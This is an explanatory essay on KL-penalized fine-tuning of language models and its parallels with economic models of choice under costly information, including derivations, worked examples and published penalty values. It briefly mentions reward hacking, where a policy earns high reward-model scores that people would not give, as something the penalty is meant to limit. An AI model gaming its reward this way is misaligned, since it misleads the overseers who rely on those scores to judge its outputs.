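# Fine-tuned language models as decision makers who pay for information

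## How fine-tuning penalizes departure from the starting model

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text so that it can continue documents, then fine-tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of fine-tuning, the model produces responses, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of those with high rewards. Most methods for learning from human preferences also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. Economists use the same formula, reward minus a penalty for leaving a default, to describe a person who must pay for information before choosing.

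*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of what pretraining alone produces. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, fixes most of this wandering. Preference tuning comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks math answers or tests code.

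### From comparisons to a reward

Because the model produces a response one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated these probabilities as a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. Here, an action is an entire response. Using this term does not imply that the model has goals or beliefs, and a raw pretrained model also has a policy.

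Training needs a number for how good a response is, and people are poor at supplying one. Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked them to pick the best of four responses instead. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores predict the labelers' choices. For pairs of responses the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use in a form equivalent to

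$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}}$$

The reward gap $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ equals the log-odds that a labeler prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means an even split, while labelers choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and about 95% at a gap of 3. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these gaps unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI asked labelers to rank four to nine responses per prompt and used every pair in each ranking. It then shifted the scores so that labeler-written answers averaged zero.

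RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker, and engineers choose the reward's units. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a set of open models, uses a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

### The charge for moving away

With a reward in hand, the standard objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

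averaged over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one from which this stage of fine-tuning starts. The penalty strength β is the amount of reward given up per unit of KL divergence, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference. The best possible policy has a simple closed form, the exponential tilt, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

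Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some randomness in the output and to keep the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of that name, presents the penalty as a way to stabilize training and limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from people.

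KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.693 nats. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037 units of reward. If A scores one unit higher than B, this change raises expected reward by 0.4, far more than the penalty.

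Moving all the way to A would incur a penalty of exactly one bit. If the reference had given A a probability of only 0.01, the penalty for certainty about A would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The order of the two distributions also matters (swapping them in the 0.9 example gives 0.511 nats). With the policy first, as here, the penalty is large for putting probability on responses the reference hardly ever produces, but surprisingly small for dropping responses it does produce, since a policy can drop half of the reference's responses, by probability, for a penalty of one bit.

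A response may run to thousands of tokens, and nobody can sum over all possible responses. The product form of the policy helps. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from $\pi$ turns the left side into the KL divergence for the whole response. Each term on the right becomes the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the partial responses that $\pi$ generates. The whole-response divergence is therefore the sum of these averaged per-token divergences. In practice, as Lambert explains, a trainer estimates it by sampling a response, adding up its token log-probabilities under each model, and taking the difference.

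The per-token terms are never negative, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could keep a model from learning to reason at length. At a drift of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 5 nats and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning accumulates 100.

### Which model serves as the reference

In the economic model, a default is what an agent does when it processes no information. The closest equivalent in the training objective is the reference policy, the only behavior that incurs no penalty. Engineers choose this policy. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, the reference was its supervised fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues also use a supervised fine-tuned model if one exists, and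 otherwise create a substitute by training on the preferred responses alone. In the earliest experiments, on summaries, Ziegler and colleagues measured departure from a pretrained model, GPT-2, though they first sharpened its probabilities to improve the quality of its samples.

The penalty usually holds a tuned model near an assistant that already follows instructions, not near a model that would produce the rambling continuation about plant varieties. The reference is a full distribution over responses to each prompt, so a tuned model that falls back on it answers as the earlier checkpoint would have, possibly with a confident guess. It says "I don't know" only if the earlier checkpoint already tended to.

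The size of the penalty also depends on the starting checkpoint. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR runs on grade-school math problems from two starting points, a weaker instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned one. Both reached the same reward, but the weaker model had to move further in KL to get there. The reference model can also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so the penalty slows the model's movement without tying it to its original behavior.

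### Three algorithms

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older, widely used method. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the trainer subtracts a penalty at each token, equal to β times the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities for that token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this penalty as part of the reward. A second network estimates how much reward to expect at each point, and the update raises the probability of tokens that led to more than expected. PPO also has a clip, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio (often 20%) in one round of updates. The clip limits movement from the policy that wrote the latest batch of responses, while the penalty discourages total distance from the reference.

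Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under the penalized objective and solve it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

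$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. No separate penalty term appears. The reference enters as the baseline for both log-ratios, and β sets how far the policy must shift to account for a given strength of human preference.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in RLVR, drops PPO's second network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, say 16, and each response's reward is measured against the group average (the original version also divides by the group's spread). The penalty is a separate term in the loss, not part of the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that this term lacks a needed weight to correct for the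 responses coming from a slightly older version of the policy. As a result, GRPO's updates do not in general follow the slope of the objective it is supposed to maximize, so the textbook formula may not accurately describe what a GRPO-trained model was optimized for.

### How large the penalty is

Published values of β span more than two orders of magnitude.

| Source and run | Algorithm | Reference policy | β |
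|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | PPO | pretrained GPT-2 | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | PPO | pretrained GPT-2 | 0.03 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | PPO | instruction-tuned model | 0.02 |
| *Llama 2*, 7B and 13B | PPO | policy before reinforcement learning | 0.01 |
| *Llama 2*, 34B and 70B | PPO | policy before reinforcement learning | 0.005 |
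| Rafailov and colleagues, usual setting | DPO | instruction-tuned model | 0.1 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | DPO | instruction-tuned model | 0.5 |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B, verifiable rewards | PPO | preference-tuned model | 0.05 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32B | GRPO | latest policy, renewed every 400 steps | 0.001 |

These numbers are in units of reward per nat, so they mean little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1, and the *Llama 2* team also standardized its scores, partly to balance them against the penalty. The *Tulu 3* report gives inconsistent values for its 70B model, with 0.07 in the list of settings and 0.7 in the text. It also uses a β of 5 for its version of DPO, but this version divides by the length of the response, so the effective β for a 500-token answer is 0.01.

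The penalty is small relative to the scale of the reward. Suppose the 8B *Tulu 3* reference solves some problem 1% of the time. A policy that kept only the correct responses, in their original proportions, would diverge from the reference by 4.6 nats. At a β of 0.05, the penalty would be 0.23, while expected reward would rise by 9.9. A decision maker facing this tradeoff would hardly ever stay with the reference on such a problem. The penalty should keep behavior close to the reference only where the responses differ very little in reward.

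Engineers choose β by trying several values and keeping one that scores well on benchmarks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that the best value depends on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, while much lower values still worked with a 70-billion-parameter one. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences from the starting model, so for some experiments they set a target divergence (6 nats for vivid text, 10 for cheerful text) and adjusted β by at most 2% per step to reach it. In a test where they could estimate the best possible policy, their trained policy fell well short of it after the usual amount of training, though longer training closed most of the gap.

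Some recent recipes have no penalty. The RLVR stage in *Olmo 3* (2025), another family of open models, leaves it out to allow freer updates, and the developers saw neither instability nor over-optimization as a result. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those trained without it. In his own team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. But in the experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty got worse as training went on when rewards were sparse. A penalty with a β of 0.04 prevented this, though it measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest responses, not from the starting model. RLHF has changed less, and Lambert reports that most implementations still include a KL penalty to a reference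 policy. Models trained without a penalty make a useful comparison, although reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to keep it fairly close to the starting point anyway.

Without its labels, the objective would probably look to an economist like that of a decision maker who starts from a default and loses β for each nat of departure from it. But the penalty applies only during training, while an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters. The finished model loses nothing when it gives a response the reference model would rarely have given. This leaves open whether the objective makes the model behave like an agent for whom information is costly.

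## Models of choice with an information cost, and what they predict

Testing whether a tuned model acts like a person who pays for information requires knowing how such a person would act. Economists and control theorists have two families of models for this. In both, the agent incurs an information cost when it moves away from a default. The default is fixed in one family, while in the other the agent chooses it based on the situations it expects to face. This matters because an agent that chooses its default sometimes stops learning altogether, while an agent with a fixed default never rules anything out.

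### A fixed default

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, describe a person with savings to invest, who reads about several options and asks the bank for advice but cannot go on searching forever. Standard decision theory ignores the resources used in the search and assumes that people simply take the action with the highest expected utility. In Ortega and Braun's model, the agent starts with an initial policy and deliberates to reach a final one. Its net payoff is the expected utility of the final policy minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. This matches the fine-tuning objective, with utility corresponding to reward and the initial policy to the reference policy.

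Their reason for using KL divergence comes from physics. Any decision maker is a physical system, and changing its state takes work. They picture a gas particle in a box. Pushing in a wall until the particle has half as much room removes one bit of uncertainty about its position, and the work this takes depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes. KL divergence is an average of such logarithms. The energy involved is far too small to matter to an investor, so the price per nat has to stand for time, effort or whatever else deliberation uses. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, also treat KL divergence as a proxy for any resource, on the grounds that processing more information always takes more of it.

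The best policy follows from a short calculation. Take a single prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$. The probabilities must sum to one, and a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ enforces this:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\mu\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)-1\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

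$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\mu=0$$

The last two terms are the same for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ turns them into a constant factor, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes its value:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

This policy is the exponential tilt, and it is the only optimum because the KL penalty is strictly convex. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

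The tilt multiplies each default probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so it never reduces a probability to zero. It also cannot raise a probability from zero. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, count this among the drawbacks of KL divergence, which becomes infinite if a policy uses an action that the default excludes. Language models rarely have this problem, because their output layer gives every token a positive probability, so a policy can choose any response and keep the divergence finite.

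The derivation does not assume that the agent lacks information. *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull, 2002) uses closely related mathematics for an agent who knows which action is best but must make an effort to carry it out reliably. A good fit to the tilt could therefore reflect a cost of control as easily as a cost of learning. Bayes' rule also has the form of a default weight multiplied by an exponential, so the fit alone would not show that the agent had incurred any cost.

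### The test equation

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, but it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

For any pair of responses, the tuned model's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. A researcher who has both models' probabilities and the reward scores can check this for each pair.

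Suppose the reference gives a common response a probability of 0.9 and a rare one 0.1, the rare response earns one more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The reference log-odds of the rare response are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Optimal tuning adds the reward gap divided by β, 1/0.5 = 2, which brings the log-odds to −0.20 and the probability to 0.451. The common response is still slightly more likely, even though it earns less reward.

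The move costs 0.41 nats, or 0.20 units of reward at this β, and raises expected reward by 0.35. Always choosing the better response would raise expected reward by 0.9 but cost ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or 1.15 units, so the agent would do better to stay at the reference.

The rare response becomes more likely than the common one when the reward gap exceeds β ln 9, which is 1.10 here. This threshold grows slowly as the reference becomes more lopsided. If the reference favored the common response by 999 to 1, the required gap would be 3.45, about three times as large. The threshold is also proportional to β, so at the *Tulu 3* value of 0.05, a gap of 0.11 would be enough to overcome a nine-to-one preference.

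### A default the agent chooses

The other family, rational inattention, starts with an agent who lacks some information and can acquire it at a cost. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, in the communications engineering sense. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what such a cost implies for a choice among a few options.

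One example is a firm that must hire one of several candidates and can decide how long to interview them and what to ask. The agent first chooses what to learn, then takes the action that looks best. It may ask about anything, but it incurs an attention cost of κ per nat of average reduction in its uncertainty. If it learns by asking yes-or-no questions, this amounts to a fixed cost per question.

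An agent of this kind never pays to distinguish between situations in which it would do the same thing anyway. As a result, its whole plan, including the questions, reduces to the probability $P(a\mid s)$ of taking each action $a$ in each state of the world $s$. Its information cost is κ times the mutual information between state and action:

$$I=\sum_s g(s)\sum_a P(a\mid s)\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

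Here $g(s)$ is the prior probability of state $s$, and $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ across all states. This cost is also a KL divergence, but it compares the agent's behavior in each state with its own average behavior. If the agent behaves the same way in every state, it has learned nothing about the state and its information cost is zero, regardless of which actions it takes.

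Gottwald and Braun show how the two families connect. Give an agent a single default $q$ for all states and charge it for KL divergence from $q$. The average charge per unit price splits into two parts:

$$\sum_s g(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q\big)=I+\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot)\,\|\,q\big)$$

The last term vanishes only when $q$ equals the agent's average behavior. If the agent can choose its default, it will choose that one, and the mutual information is all it still has to pay. The optimal choice rule that Matějka and McKay derive is again a tilt, with average behavior in place of the reference:

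$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\kappa}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\kappa}}$$

where $u(a,s)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in state $s$. The catch is that $P(a)$ is itself part of the solution. It depends on the payoffs, the prior and κ, and all of these can change.

### When learning stops

In a small example, there are two states, with prior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each has one matching action. The agent earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and κ is 1. If the agent learned nothing about the state, it would always take the action that matches the more likely one and be right 70% of the time.

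The choice rule determines how confident the agent will be when it acts. Each state must be $e^{1/\kappa}=2.72$ times as probable when the agent takes the matching action as when it takes the other one. Only one pair of beliefs meets this condition for both states: whichever action the agent takes, it is 73.1% sure that the action is right. Its belief in the likelier state is therefore either 0.731 or 0.269. These beliefs must average out to the prior of 0.7, since an agent cannot expect evidence to shift its opinion in a known direction. If $m$ is the share of occasions on which it takes the likelier action, then

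$$0.731\,m+0.269\,(1-m)=0.7$$

and $m$ is 0.933. So the agent takes the likelier action 93% of the time, although that action is right only 70% of the time. In the rarer state it does the right thing on just 16% of occasions. Its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 73.1%, and the attention costs 0.029, so nearly all the gain goes on paying for it.

Gottwald and Braun's method reaches the same answer by tilting the default in each state, making the resulting average the new default, and repeating until the default stops changing. From a default of 0.7, the first round gives 0.743, the second gives 0.776, and the process settles at 0.933.

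If the prior is above 0.731, no weighted average of 0.731 and 0.269 can equal it, so the agent learns nothing and always takes the action that suits the likelier state. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, gives a general condition for when an action goes unused. Here, the agent never takes the other action when $g/e+(1-g)\,e$ is below 1, where $g$ is the prior probability of the likelier state. The sum is 1.07 at a prior of 0.7, so some attention is worthwhile, but 0.96 at a prior of 0.75, so none is. The cutoff also depends on the information cost κ. It is 0.881 when κ is 0.5 and 0.622 when κ is 2, so an agent with a prior of 0.7 would learn nothing when κ is 2.

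Corners like this are typical of rational inattention. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a seller who could charge any price but alternates between a regular price and a sale price. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, proved that an agent with limited capacity can easily end up using only a discrete set of actions even when nothing in the problem is discrete.

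A fixed default never produces such a corner. Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.8, a fixed default that also gives the likelier action a probability of 0.8, and a β of 1. In the rarer state, it still takes the right action 40% of the time. A rationally inattentive agent with the same prior and payoffs and a κ of 1 would never take that action.

Psychologists study the same choice rule as policy compression. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three images. In some tasks, several images shared a correct key. People were biased toward the keys they pressed most often overall, and time pressure strengthened the bias. A standard reinforcement learning model could not reproduce this pattern because it has no term for average behavior and spreads mistakes evenly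 over the wrong keys. The result is some direct evidence that, at least in people, the default is their own habit across situations.

### The three predictions

The reference policy is fixed in advance and varies by prompt, so it is not the tuned model's average behavior. Fine-tuning therefore belongs with the fixed-default models. It is closest to a version in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016), where the agent has a separate initial strategy for each situation. With the reference policy as the default, the test equation yields three predictions about a policy that fully maximizes the objective.

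**If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the tuned policy is identical to the reference policy on that prompt.** More generally, any two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy, whatever the other responses earn.

Uncertainty about rewards has this effect only when the responses have equal expected reward. In the model of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the exponent contains expected reward divided by β. Suppose an agent thinks one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another 40%, and a correct answer earns 1. The expected rewards differ by 0.2, so with β at 0.1, the agent's default odds of choosing the first answer over the second are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. An agent can therefore be quite unsure of the answer and still move far from its default.

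**Prior log-odds carry over with a slope of 1.** If we plot tuned log-odds against reference log-odds for many pairs of responses with the same reward gap, the points should fall on a line with a slope of exactly 1, above the diagonal by the reward gap divided by β. A slope below 1 would mean that training had partly erased the model's earlier leanings, and a slope above 1 would mean that it had exaggerated them. This prediction is much stricter than the claim that a tuned model resembles its starting point, which would hold after almost any gentle training procedure.

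The prediction depends only on probabilities, not on meaning. If the reference gives a paraphrase and a flat contradiction the same probability, shifting the policy toward either has the same information cost. Human stickiness does not seem to work this way. Evans and colleagues analyzed data from a repeated game in which players decide how many of 40 tokens to put into a common pool. The vast majority of changes from one round to the next were smaller than 5 tokens. KL divergence does not measure how close one action is to another, so it cannot explain why people prefer small steps.

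Each extra unit of reward raises the log-odds by 1/β, which is 2 at a β of 0.5 and 10 at a β of 0.1. Economists normally have to estimate the information cost from behavior, which makes it easier to fit a theory to whatever they observe. For a language model, β is that cost, so when it is published the predicted slope is known, and it is often steep. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 should multiply the odds by about 150.

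Two features of real training make the number harder to interpret. One is that the reference can change during training, as it does in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each time it is replaced, the policy can move further from the original reference. If every round ran to its optimum, $n$ rounds would have the same effect as a single round with β divided by $n$. The objective is still not rational inattention, because the new reference is the latest policy for each prompt and not an average across prompts.

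The other complication is that 1/β assumes a constant price. Gottwald and Braun start from a budget, a maximum KL divergence that the agent may not exceed, and derive the price as the multiplier on that limit. The two formulations give the same policy for a single problem but differ when the stakes change. If the budget is binding, doubling every reward doubles the implied β and leaves the best policy unchanged. Matějka and McKay make the same point about Sims's fixed capacity, noting that only an agent facing a constant price per unit will acquire more information when more is at stake. Ziegler and colleagues in effect set a budget when they adjusted β to hit a target divergence, so multiplying all the rewards in those runs by a constant should not change the final policy.

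People seem to fall between a fixed information budget and a constant price per bit. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) analyzed the choices of 119 people who matched keys to images for a main reward of either 2.5 cents or 0.025 cents. Their key presses depended more closely on the image when the reward was large, which a fixed budget would not allow. But in all four of the paper's experiments, a cost that includes the square of the information fit better than a constant price per bit. Under such a cost, each additional unit of reward would change behavior less than the one before. The evidence on reward size is weaker than it looks, because participants responded to the tiny reward far more strongly than any of the cost models allowed. To fit the models, the researchers had to assume that a correct answer in the low-reward condition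 felt 75% as valuable as one in the high-reward condition.

### Where the two families disagree

The two families can predict exactly the same choices when the options are evenly matched in advance. If the prior in the matching example is changed to 0.5, the rationally inattentive agent chooses each action half the time on average. An agent with a fixed default of 0.5 for each action then chooses with the same probabilities, and both agents are right 73% of the time in each state. An experiment with perfectly balanced options therefore could not distinguish the two kinds of agent.

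The original prior of 0.7 does separate them. The next table shows how often each agent takes the right action as the payoff for a match increases. The price per nat is 1 throughout, and the fixed default assigns the more likely action probability 0.7 in both states.

| Payoff for a match | Fixed default, likelier state | Fixed default, rarer state | Chosen default, likelier state | Chosen default, rarer state |
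|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 41.4% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 53.8% | 97.4% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 96.0% | 69.7% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 95.9% | 99.2% | 95.8% |

With a fixed default, raising the payoff from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the log-odds of the right action in both states. With a chosen default, the same change lowers the log-odds by 0.46 in the more likely state and raises them by 2.46 in the less likely one. Higher stakes make it worthwhile to look more carefully, so the agent relies less on its default and sometimes abandons it when it was right. If raising the stakes lowers the log-odds in some situations, that is evidence against a fixed default, but not against costly information in general.

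The families also differ in the default behavior they predict. If rewards are flat for one prompt but not for others, an agent whose default is the reference policy responds as that policy would to the same prompt. A rationally inattentive agent does whatever it does most often across all prompts, such as picking the first option in a list. If rewards are flat everywhere, rational inattention makes no prediction, because every habit earns the same reward and requires no information about the prompt.

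Suppose a reward model scores polite answers 0.15 higher than blunt ones on every prompt, and the reference produces the two equally often. With β at 0.1 and the reference as a fixed default, 18% of the answers are still blunt. A rationally inattentive agent would never be blunt, however high its attention cost, because it knows in advance that polite answers always score higher. Matějka and McKay show that such an agent never selects an action if another action does better in every state.

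Adding an option can also have different effects under a fixed default and under rational inattention. With a fixed default, the tuned odds between two existing responses stay the same as long as their reference odds do. A rationally inattentive agent may start choosing an action it used to ignore, as in an example from Matějka and McKay. One action pays 1/2 for certain, while a risky one pays 0 in a probable state and 1 in an improbable one. If the improbable state is unlikely enough, the agent takes the certain payoff without checking which state holds. Adding a third action, with a large gain in the probable state and an equally large loss in the improbable one, makes it worth finding out. When the agent then learns that the improbable state holds, it takes the risky action, even though that action's payoffs have not changed.

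Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, combines the two families in a single model, where shifting overall behavior away from a fixed default has one price and varying behavior from state to state has another. With κ as the price of varying behavior across states and η as the ratio of the first price to the second, the log-odds of option $a$ over option $b$ in state $s$ are

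$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(b\mid s)}=\frac{u(a,s)-u(b,s)}{\kappa}+\eta\log\frac{\phi(a)}{\phi(b)}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

where $\phi$ is the fixed default. Setting η to 1 gives the test equation, with κ in the role of β, and setting it to 0 gives Matějka and McKay's rule. Corners are possible only when η is exactly 0. Even a very small price for leaving the fixed default is enough to keep every option in use.

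Engh applies the model to consumer choice, where $\phi$ describes how often people come across each product. Economists can seldom observe this directly, and Engh warns that data from a single market may not be enough to separate η from $\phi$. Engh proposes comparing choices between two existing products before and after a third enters. If entry doesn't change how often people come across one relative to the other, the log odds of choosing one over the other should change within any state by 1 − η times as much as they change overall.

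Default probabilities are easier to obtain for language models with downloadable weights, because researchers can read them directly from the reference model. To measure average behavior, they need options that mean the same thing in every prompt, such as "accept" and "refuse". They also have to allow for a reference that varies with the prompt, unlike Engh's $\phi$. They could then regress a tuned model's log-odds on the reward gap, the reference log-odds and the tuned model's average log-odds. If the coefficient on the reference log-odds were below 1, but it and the coefficient on the average log-odds summed to 1, the tuned model would look like an agent that had partly chosen its own default. If the reference coefficient were below 1 and the two did not sum to 1, neither family of models would fit.

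## Agent or Bayesian posterior? Two readings of the same formula

If a tuned model's log-odds exactly matched the test equation's prediction, an economist could read them as the behavior of an agent that weighs reward against the price of information. A statistician could read the same log-odds as the result of updating a prior distribution on some evidence. Both readings fit the formula, but the economist and the statistician would disagree about what β means, and so about what to expect when the rewards change.

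### The case for an agent

An economist reads the objective as describing an agent whose fixed default is the reference policy, and who treats reward as utility and gives up β units of utility for each nat of information. This agent is boundedly rational in the sense used by Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, where the term means deciding and planning with limited resources.

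Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, distinguish mechanistic models, which describe what an agent does while reasoning, from "as if" models, which describe only the resulting behavior. An as-if model is enough for the three predictions, so the claim need not be that a language model deliberates. However, *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) likens the attention mechanism inside a transformer to rational inattention.

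Pedro Ortega, who used to lead DeepMind's Safety Analysis Team, applied the agent model directly to language models in his draft *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2024). He starts from rate-distortion theory, the branch of communications engineering that studies the fewest bits needed to keep errors below a given level. A language model supplies the prior over strings, a reward model scores them, and the objective is the usual penalized one. His β is the inverse of the one used here.

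The draft also makes the information cost concrete. To act on the best policy, the agent draws responses from the reference until one is accepted, accepting each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest available reward. The accepted responses follow the exponential tilt exactly.

In the earlier example, the reference gives the better response a probability of 0.1, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. This procedure then accepts 22% of draws, so it needs 4.5 draws on average. At a β of 0.05, it accepts almost only the better response and needs 10 draws on average. An agent with a smaller penalty on information therefore searches longer. When the search gets too long, Ortega suggests taking small steps by accepting a larger share of draws, fine-tuning the model on the accepted ones, and starting again from the new model.

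He also values the penalty as protection against a wrong reward function. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) shows that an agent with an information penalty acts as if an adversary could lower the reward of whatever it favors. In the example, subtracting $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each response's reward adjusts for the change in its probability. The better response's reward falls by 0.753, from 1 to 0.247, and the worse one's rises from 0 to 0.247. The adjusted rewards are equal, so the agent has no reason to shift more probability toward either response. This fits the use of the penalty to limit reward hacking.

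The main advantage of the agent reading is that it predicts behavior under changed incentives. If β is a price, a researcher can measure it under one set of rewards and use it to predict behavior under another. Ortega describes how to do this without knowing β in advance. The researcher trains the same learner many times, multiplying the losses by factors ranging from 0 to 1, but always scores the result on the original losses. Comparing the average score across these runs with the score when the factor is 1 gives the information cost.

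The same identity holds for a fixed reference. In the example, expected reward is 0.451 at full scale and averages 0.247 over all scales. The difference of 0.204 is about equal to the divergence, 0.41 nats, multiplied by its weight of 0.5. Ortega tried his method on a regression task with a network of 32 hidden units and a kernel method, both very different from a language model. He also warns that changing the optimizer or the architecture between runs can change the learner's cost function, so the runs would no longer trace a single tradeoff.

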